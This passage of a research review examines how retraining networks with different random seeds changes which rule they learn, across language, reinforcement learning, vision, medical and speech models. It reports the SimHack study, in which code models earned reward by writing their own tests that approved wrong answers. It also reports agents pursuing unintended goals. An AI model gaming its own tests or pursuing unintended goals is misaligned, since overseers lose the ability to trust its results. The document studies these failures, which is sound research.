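The random seed also affected the results. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 0.17 to 0.90, although only their starting weights and the order of their training examples differed. Even the best made mistakes on about one test sentence in ten. None of the 100 runs with this design scored 0.95 or higher, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such scores at about 3%.

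The medians are less informative about rare outcomes. A median of 0.05 means that at least half of the networks scored 0.05 or lower, but the rest could have scored much higher. A design with a very low median could therefore still have a useful hit rate.

A network design that scored high on one task could score low on a similar one. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to change sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The correct verb is "swims", which agrees with "zebra", but a rule based on word order gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every design without a supplied tree had a median score of 0.05 or less, including the GRU that had scored 0.78 on questions. The tree-based network scored 0.94.

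These networks could learn the structural rule when the data required it. A GRU without attention had a median of 0.01 on the ambiguous questions, but it chose the correct auxiliary every time after training on examples that ruled out the word-order rule.

### Runs that pass one test and fail another

An intended rule usually has several consequences, and a run can get some of them right without the others. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 LSTMs to replace each symbol in a sequence with three symbols from a set assigned to that symbol. The training sequences had five to ten symbols, with no repeats. A network that had learned only the replacement rule would also handle repeated symbols and sequences of other lengths.

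| Test | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as training | 99.73% | 99.85% | 99.88% |
| Repeated symbols | 45.70% | 86.67% | 99.85% |
| One to four symbols | 32.80% | 64.36% | 96.35% |
| Eleven to fifteen symbols | 0.15% | 32.09% | 97.60% |

The networks scored almost the same on the ordinary test but very differently on the others. The network that scored highest on long sequences, with 97.60%, scored lowest of all 50 on repeated symbols. Across the runs, the correlation between these two scores was −0.71. No network averaged more than 79.52% over the three unusual tests.

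A designer could have found a network among these 50 that handled long sequences well, but not one that learned the whole rule. With no successes in 50 runs, the upper limit on the success rate for the whole rule is about 6%. The negative correlation suggests that the chance of passing all three tests is lower than the product of the chances of passing each one. Weber and colleagues had already used some unusual sequences to choose the training settings, so an ordinary setup might do even worse.

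### The overlap of two multiplication tables

One experiment with 10,000 runs used groups from mathematics. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, and its multiplication table lists all the results. Two groups of the same size can share many entries in their tables.

For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group when added as on a four-hour clock, where 3 + 3 = 2. They form a different group when written in binary and added without carrying, where 3 + 3 = 0. Each cell below gives the clock result, then the binary one.

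| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| **1** | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| **2** | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| **3** | 3 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |

The two rules agree in 12 of the 16 cells, so someone who saw only those 12 could complete the table correctly for either group. The experimenters trained small networks on the shared cells of much larger tables, then checked how each network filled in the rest.

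The two groups in the first pair had 120 elements each, and their tables agreed in 55% of the cells. Of 100 networks with different starting weights, about 4% learned the first group, about 6% learned the second, and about 90% learned neither. Too few networks learned either group to show which one is more likely to be learned.

The experimenters then trained 10,000 smaller networks on a pair of groups with 24 elements each. Of these networks, 6.5% learned one group, 0.5% learned the other and 93% learned neither. A designer would need 45 runs for a 95% chance of getting the more common group at least once, and 598 runs for the rarer one. On average, those 598 runs would produce about three networks with the rarer group, 39 with the more common one and 556 with neither.

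For another pair, whose tables agreed in 75% of the cells, the only group any network learned was the commutative one, where the order of the two elements makes no difference. The experimenters thought the networks might favour it because it is simpler, but they found no measure of simplicity that correctly predicted the preferred group in every case. For a fourth pair, no network learned either group.

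Training loss helped somewhat in identifying which of the 10,000 networks had learned one of the two groups. Networks that had learned the more common group tended to have the lowest loss, followed by those that had learned the rarer group, then the rest. Keeping only low-loss networks would therefore have removed many that had learned neither group, though it would have kept many others. It would also have favoured the more common group, even if the designer wanted the rarer one.

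### Networks that follow neither rule

Avoiding one wrong rule isn't enough, because many networks learned neither group. In the 10,000-run experiment, about 9,350 networks did not learn the more common group, and only about 50 of those, or one in 187, learned the rarer one. A test that checked only for the more common group would have passed all 9,350.

When the experimenters trained networks on a random 60% of the shared cells, the networks always filled in the remaining shared cells correctly, so they had generalised perfectly in distribution. Yet most still followed neither group in the other cells, and their answers there generally weren't a simple mixture of the two groups either.

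Training can also produce a third rule that nobody expected. In Li and colleagues' experiment on strings of brackets, 18 of the single-layer Transformers accepted any out-of-distribution string that began with an opening bracket, without counting the brackets or checking their nesting. The same networks were at least 99% accurate on the training strings, many of which this rule would have misclassified. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

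All 18 came from the 30 single-layer networks trained without weight decay, a technique that steadily shrinks the weights during training. The other 60 single-layer networks, trained with weight decay, all learned to count. So weight decay made the outcomes more consistent but did not produce the nesting rule.

The share of Transformers counted as following the nesting rule also depended heavily on the standard. Of all 270, 28 (about 10%) applied the rule to at least 90% of the strings on which the two rules disagreed, but only three (about 1%) applied it to all of them. These percentages are averages over settings that differed widely.

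### Transformers that split into two clusters

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) later repeated the question task with Transformers and found that other sentences in the training data could largely determine which rule the networks learned. They trained 50 networks with different seeds on each of several datasets. The training questions always fitted both rules. The networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied which statements were used.

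Some of these statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without any such statements, none of the 50 networks learned the structural rule for questions. When all the copied statements were of this kind, most of the networks learned it. Replacing just 1% of them with simpler statements made the structural rule much less common. A designer may therefore be able to make the intended rule much more common without labelling any examples that distinguish it from other rules, although it may be hard to predict which additional data will help.

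With mixed data, every run whose behaviour settled followed either the structural rule or the word-order rule on all the test questions. Other runs kept switching between the two, even though their accuracy on ordinary questions was steady. When the copied statements contained fewer than five different sentence structures, the networks applied the structural rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 50 or more, they reliably learned it as a general rule, and in between many runs were unstable.

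*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the split with 80 seeds per setting and showed that it depends on network size. On one data mixture, three-layer networks all tended to score around 70% on the disambiguating questions, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks each followed one rule more consistently, but not all followed the same rule.

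Zhao and colleagues also trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks failed however wide they were. Once networks were large enough for any to succeed, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The most common outcome still changed abruptly from failure to success, so someone who trained one network at each size could have mistaken the gradual rise for a sudden new ability.

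The same thing happened when they partly retrained Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million weights. They gave its last layers new random weights and trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some of the 80 runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored almost zero. When they made up more than 20%, all the runs learned the format. A version three times as large learned it reliably even at 10%. The final training losses showed no sign of two groups, so a designer could not have used them to pick out the successful runs.

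### When the choice becomes fixed

Starting weights don't always determine the outcome. Liška and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from a set of starting weights that had led to a perfect score, and another 1,000 from a set that had led to failure. The two groups had similar distributions of scores. The outcome seems to have depended on the order of the examples and of the weight updates, which varied from run to run. But at a hit rate of 0.75%, each group would contain only seven or eight hits, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two starts.

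In the experiment on brackets, starting weights and data order mattered about equally. Changing either one could shift a network's accuracy on the disambiguating strings by more than 90 percentage points. For the group tables, training used all the examples at every step, so the starting weights were the only random choice.

Early training is very sensitive to small changes. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that changing a new network's weights by as little as 0.01% led to a very different final network, and that networks became steadily less sensitive as training went on. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) found similar early sensitivity to even smaller changes. Both papers compared networks by checking whether the loss rises along the straight line between their weights. A rise shows that training ended in different parts of the loss landscape,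 but the two networks may still follow the same rule.

The group experiment tested the rule itself. The experimenters made small random changes to a network's weights at different points in training and then continued training. They found evidence that the outcome became fixed some time after the start of training but well before it showed in the network's answers. One network briefly moved towards the wrong group before returning to the one it finally learned.

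A network's answers can also change long after it fits the training data. On the original version of the question data, all of Qin and colleagues' networks followed the word-order rule when their training loss levelled off, and many began to use the structural rule only later. Li and colleagues found that networks often began to use the nesting rule long after their accuracy on ordinary strings had stopped improving. A designer who ended every run when loss or accuracy levelled off would find far fewer networks that use the intended rule, and perhaps none in the question experiment.

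These late changes are unusual, because a network normally changes little once it fits its data. Weight decay is one likely reason, since it keeps changing the weights even when the errors are close to zero. In the question experiment, sentences that favour different rules may also have kept pushing the weights in different directions.

A network that has learned the intended rule can still lose it if later training data don't require it. In the group experiments, networks trained on data that identified one group, then only on the cells that group shares with a second group. About 7% partly lost the group they had learned, while still getting every shared cell right. With the two groups swapped, the figure was 8%.

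### Raising the hit rate without more seeds

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, measured how much the length and method of training affect the hit rate. The task was to predict how a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes over time. In the main version, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. These three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never gave the networks the correct result for one of them. The networks could infer that result only from later steps, where a wrong prediction leads to errors in neighbouring cells.

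After 50 passes over the data, 8 of 80 runs had produced the missing result. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. At the first success rate, a designer would need 29 runs, or 1,450 passes in total, for a 95% chance of at least one success. At the second, two runs, or 440 passes, are enough. Longer training therefore took far fewer total passes than more seeds would, even on the harder patterns.

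The training method made an even bigger difference on a more complicated rule with eight of its 32 patterns withheld. All ten runs succeeded when the networks predicted four steps at a time and training could adjust the networks smoothly across all four. Only one in ten succeeded when the networks had to round their predictions to 0 or 1 between steps. None succeeded when the networks predicted a single step, because the data then contained no information about the results for the withheld patterns.

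The design of the network can matter just as much. When Li and colleagues trained networks on brackets, many Transformers learned the counting rule, but none of the LSTMs did, and all of the LSTMs were closer to the nesting rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained Transformers with 30 seeds per setting. In the best two-layer setting, 77% of runs avoided a shortcut, while single-layer networks rarely did. The share of successful two-layer runs rose as the training data became more unbalanced.

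Liška and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to be likely to get one network that solved the lookup-table task, but the task later became much easier. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study in which networks consistently solved it when researchers also taught them where to direct their attention. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) used a version with longer sequences of tables, on which standard Transformers failed but a modified design got every answer right.

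## Reinforcement learning agents retrained with different seeds

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The intended rule here is a goal, such as reaching a particular object, and several goals can earn the same reward in training. A new seed can also change more than in supervised learning, because the agent's actions affect which situations it learns from.

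### A coin that is always at the right end

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles but behaved as if their goal was to go right.

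In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal the designer didn't intend. An agent that gets stuck has failed in a different way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, note that the outcome depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the starting weights. On CoinRun the inductive biases seem to dominate, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds. Changing the training levels helped much more than changing the seed, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

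Wrong goals other than "go right" also fit the training levels, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to that wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A designer who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

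A raw score can also make the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun*, a paper about training agents with several candidate goals, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with an agent that treats the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this agent would, so the coin may have had a slight effect.

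### One hundred agents trained to reach a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem 89% of the time, so they seemed to follow colour instead of shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agents in this test saw a shrunken version of each image, in which the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. In many mazes the agent couldn't have chosen the line because it couldn't see it.

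They built a simpler version with pure colours, a 5 × 5 maze and no dead ends. A run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train over 1,000 agents. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first.

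They also recorded how many steps each agent took to reach an object, to distinguish a change of goal from a loss of skill. A trained agent typically took 4 steps, and a random one 96. They used an invisible object to measure how often an agent steps on one object on its way to the other. This happened about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

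When agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly favoured the gem, but several equally capable agents had no preference. With a green line, many favoured the line and others still favoured the gem. With a blue line, all favoured the gem, and some became much slower. The share of agents that seemed to follow shape therefore depended heavily on the line's colour.

### The colour channels

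An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels. The table lists the channels in which each object is visible against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
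| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

An agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. An agent that uses only the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while one that uses only the green channel can't detect a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that much of the apparent choice between colour and shape came from this arbitrary choice of channel.

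The original mazes had textured backgrounds with uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which could have made one colour channel more useful than another. The researchers therefore trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, as they would if the textures had caused the difference. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

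The explanation also predicts that agents which favour the green line over the red one will favour the yellow gem over the red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. This is good evidence that channels matter, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained.

Channels alone can't explain why an agent would favour a red line over a yellow gem, because both are equally visible in the red channel. The tie-breaker could be shape, or a tendency to avoid objects that also appear in the green channel. Channels alone also don't explain the result of another experiment, in which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red channel showed the line, and the researchers expected all the agents to generalise in the same way. When the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem,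 about half went to each, which the researchers could not explain.

### How a colour rule can pass for shape

Suppose the designer wants agents to go to lines of any colour but tests them only with a green line and a yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel may go to the line and appear to have learned the rule. If the designer replaces the green line with a red one, the same agent detects only the gem and goes there. It may have learned something about shape within one channel, but it hasn't learned the intended rule.

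More mazes with the same two objects would not reveal the mistake, because both rules lead to the green line. The designer has to think of the colour channels first to find an example where the two rules lead to different objects.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent that goes to a yellow gem instead of a red line may be following green, even though it appears to follow yellow. If so, it might well choose a green line over the gem.

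Many of the first 100 agents would have passed the green-line test, but none favoured the blue line, so none went to the line in all three colours. This puts the upper limit on the hit rate for "go to lines" at about 3%. When true hits are this rare, false passes can easily outnumber them, and here every pass on the green-line test would have been false.

One of the agents trained on black backgrounds may have come closer to the intended generalisation. It favoured the green line over the red line, and the red line over the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both colour and shape, with shape mattering more. A designer would still want to test the agent with other colours and check that it goes to lines because they are lines.

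### One agent in 512

To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, so an agent has more ways to find the line. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded its preference and speed for each pair.

About ten of the 512 agents were unusual. One was the only agent to strongly favour a white gem over a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Two others didn't favour the white line over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. One had no colour preference and did well in every test. Another seemed to have circular preferences, but these were so weak that the researchers attributed them to chance.

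The agent that favoured the white gem is encouraging for someone who wants an unusual rule. If the designer had wanted agents to follow white instead of shape, it would have been the only clear success in that test. At a rate of one in 512, a designer who stopped after 100 runs would have an 82% chance of finding no such agent, and would need 1,533 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

However, a single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 90, so the number of runs needed could be from about 275 to 60,000. The researchers also found these agents by sorting and clustering 22 measurements per agent, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Such a search will often find an agent that is unique in some way, which doesn't show that a particular rule the designer has in mind would appear once in 512 runs.

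Rare outcomes can also be harmful. A designer might train ten agents, find that they all behave well, and then train an eleventh to deploy. If one run in 512 learns a dangerous goal, there is a 98% chance that none of the first ten will learn it. Testing other runs therefore cannot replace testing the agent that will be deployed.

We can't tell from the simplified maze how common such outliers are in larger systems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that the maze may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful general rule, and that real images rarely contain pure colours. A more varied environment might make the choice of channel irrelevant, or introduce other arbitrary choices that are harder to notice.

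### Whether colour or shape wins in other mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects with various colours and shapes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of the earlier study's result. Agents evidently don't always favour colour, but it isn't clear what reversed the preference, because the mazes, objects and images all differed between the two studies.

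Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, so they couldn't measure how often retraining with different seeds produces the intended generalisation. But a simple model predicted the preferences of their 298 agents fairly well from training history alone, which it couldn't have done if the seed had determined most of the outcomes. Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first. A designer might therefore influence the final goal more by changing the order of training tasks than by changing the seed.

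### When the seed changes the timing

A seed can affect both whether and when an agent learns the intended goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was often in the top-left corner of a grid and otherwise anywhere on it. They used 12 settings with 14 or 15 seeds each. Over a typical training run, the mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

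These changes happened at different training steps in different runs, and in one setting some runs skipped the middle stage. A designer who stopped every run at the same step could therefore find different goals across runs that longer training would have removed. Elliott and colleagues note that one of their agents would have counted as misaligned if they had stopped its training early.

Longer training could correct the goal because many of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such levels were needed. In two environments, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In a third, the figure was about 1%. When the training method sought out levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best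 possible reward, 1% was enough in the corner task. These are averages over several seeds, so they don't show how often a single run succeeded. The method also needs a correct reward on the levels that separate the goals, which the designer lacks if no such levels are available.

Timing also varies between seeds in language models. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned to write code. In one version of the task, a model could earn full reward by solving the problem or by writing its own test that approved a wrong answer. The researchers measured how long it took for at least half of a model's answers to exploit such a loophole. For each of eight training setups, they repeatedly split the ten seeds into two groups of five. The two groups' median times differed by 23.5% on average.

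Changing the order of the training problems had a larger effect. Cheating took over an average of 96.6% later with four orderings chosen with the help of a simulator than with four simpler orderings. Deng and colleagues also found that the models' initial rate of cheating didn't determine when cheating took over. A run with little cheating at the end of training may just have ended before cheating took over, so a designer who selects it and trains it further could lose the behaviour they selected it for.

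## Repeated runs on natural images, speech and text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the ambiguity into the training data. Ordinary text, image and speech datasets contain unplanned shortcuts, and runs with almost the same in-distribution accuracy can differ widely on other inputs. But even the best run usually performs much worse than the intended rule would, so a wide spread between runs is weak evidence that more runs would find that rule.

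### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a standard dataset not designed to be ambiguous.

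One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This works for "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and "The tourists called the authors", but fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the subject and object are swapped.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples. The researchers then tested the runs on HANS, a separate test set that includes sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows how the runs did on five kinds of these pairs.

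| Kind of pair | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Scores on swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%. The best run was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, since HANS counts only two answers, "implies" and "does not imply". A run that had learned the grammatical rule would get nearly all the swapped sentences right and would also handle passives, where no run scored above 4%. The range is therefore weak evidence that a few more runs would have reached 100%.

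Every run scored at least 93% on the word-overlap pairs where "implies" was correct, so the better runs had learned something rather than simply avoiding that answer. Still, none of the 100 runs came close to mastering the rule, which puts the upper limit on the share of runs that would master it at about 3%.

These differences barely showed on ordinary MNLI examples. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and all 100 runs were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815. In one of these, the first sentence has a man leaving one horse behind and borrowing another, and the second sentence swaps the two horses. Natural data can therefore contain exceptions to a shortcut, but there were apparently too few here to stop the networks from relying on it.

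### Photographs and medical records

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several other applications. They retrained each model with new seeds, confirmed that the runs scored almost the same on in-distribution data, and then tested them under conditions that matter in practice. They also checked whether in-distribution accuracy predicted scores on these tests, and whether the differences between runs were larger than chance would produce.

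For photographs, they trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They also fine-tuned a bigger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. The table gives each network's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
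|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 runs was more than twenty times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the training data do not determine how well a network recognises pixelated pictures. The result is less encouraging for a designer who wants a robust network, because even a run two standard deviations above the mean would recognise only about a quarter of them. Switching to BiT raised mean accuracy on pixelated pictures by 36 percentage points.

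Runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers. Two ResNet-50 runs had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet but disagreed on about 51% of its pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. Each run got about three quarters of the ObjectNet pictures wrong, so much of this disagreement is probably between different wrong answers.

One of the medical cases was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times and tested each run on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The runs differed more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the new camera's smaller test set was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the runs gave risk estimates that were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new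 one. A hospital that checked only familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either run.

Another model predicted kidney injury from hospital records. Such a model can use signs of illness, but also the time of day and the choice of blood tests, which partly reflect hospital routine. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed some of the tests, two runs that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time information did equally well in distribution. Deleting a known shortcut like this from the data is more reliable than looking for a seed that produces a model that doesn't use it.

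### Six runs of a speech recogniser

The contrast was even sharper in a recent speech recognition experiment. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with a two-billion-weight language component to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, once for each of six seeds. They measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong.

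The six runs' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out LibriSpeech recordings. On Common Voice, which has more varied speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. Choosing the run with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech would have selected the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

The seed also affected how accurate the model was for different groups. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual error bar for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A developer who trained one model could therefore greatly underestimate how much this error rate depends on the seed.

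All six runs began with the same weights. The seed affected only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the order of the examples. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off for four of the seeds, 78% of the spread in their main fairness measure remained, so data order is probably the main cause, although they did not control tiny arithmetic differences between runs.

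Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings, including harder ones, made the seed matter much less on most measures. Training for three passes over the original 460 hours, instead of one, made the runs differ more. In a version with an eight-billion-weight language component, three runs were also much closer on LibriSpeech (0.06 points apart) than on Common Voice (2.66 points apart).

### When variation between runs is harmless

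Jordan (2024) argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (also titled "Calibrated Chaos") that most differences between runs on standard tests are noise. The paper includes 60,000 runs of a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

To test whether high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points between runs, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set.

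Jordan also explained why equally good runs get different scores. Suppose that 30% of runs label a certain group of pictures "cat". In practice, about 30% of those pictures turn out to be cats. For tasks with two classes, Jordan proved that if this match is exact and all runs are equally good, the variance of the test score is

e / (2n),

where e is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. Retraining until the score improves would therefore mostly select a run that suits those particular examples.

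This is good evidence about in-distribution tests, but it doesn't cover disambiguating examples. Jordan found more variation when the test data came from a different source. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs, results on three such test sets had at least six times the variance of results on the ordinary one, so the standard deviation was at least 2.4 times as large. That spread is still modest for photographs, and much smaller than the one D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated pictures.

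Fine-tuning can also be unstable on in-distribution tests. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Choosing the best of many runs could therefore produce a genuinely better large model, but would barely improve the small one.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured how much overall accuracy and individual answers varied between seeds for language models on two standard collections of tasks, and found considerable variation in both.

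Whether a seed that scores well on one test set also scores well on another seems to depend on the task. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. For handwritten digits, the correlation between runs' scores on two test sets was always at least 96.6%. For the Mars Frost dataset, it fell as low as 31.1%. A designer who picks the best of many runs should therefore check it on new examples. In the speech experiment, the spread between seeds barely changed when the researchers almost quadrupled the number of recordings in their accent test, so little of that spread came from having too few recordings.

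### Restarting fine-tuning or pretraining

Many of these experiments repeated only fine-tuning. The 100 BERT models differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer, so they all started with any preference for word overlap that BERT had learned in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating pretraining as well would produce more variation.

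D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. For each test, they compared the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation among fine-tunings of the same pretrained model. Their figures imply that pretraining seeds accounted for about a sixth of the variance in accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, and about half on one test with misspelled sentences. Five pretraining runs allow only rough estimates, but repeating only fine-tuning evidently samples a narrower range of models. On HANS, the variation it misses seems fairly small.

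The pretraining seed can matter more for other shortcuts. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times. They trained classifiers on top of each model to decide whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that mention a person's occupation. The wording settles the answer, but a model can instead rely on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

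Accuracy was about 62.6% for all the pretraining seeds, but the correlation between a model's gender preferences and employment statistics for 60 occupations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending mainly on the pretraining seed. With only 60 occupations, a correlation of 0.1 could easily arise by chance, so the best seeds may have produced models with little or no tendency to follow the employment statistics.

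This is one of the more favourable results for repeated runs, because a designer who tested all 25 models could have found one that largely avoided the shortcut. But even the models with low correlations got more than a third of the sentences wrong, so they had not learned the intended rule.

If pretraining determines which rule a model learns, more fine-tuning runs add very little. Suppose 10% of pretraining runs lead to the intended rule, regardless of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning five pretrained models 20 times each gives 100 final models, but the chance that at least one learns the intended rule is only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 100 separate pretraining runs, the chance would be above 99.99%. With a single pretrained model, it stays at 10% even after a thousand fine-tuning runs.

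Few developers can repeat pretraining that often. Sellam and colleagues trained a model with about 110 million weights, and each run took 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so one run of a model with a thousand times as many weights and a hundred times as much text would take about 170 million hours on the same chips. That is more than 300 times as long as 299 runs of the small model, the number needed for a 95% chance that at least one run succeeds if each has a 1% chance.

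### Whether larger language models converge

Larger models might also vary less between runs, which would make extra pretraining runs less useful as well as more expensive. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. It measured how much next-word probabilities differed, on average, between two runs.

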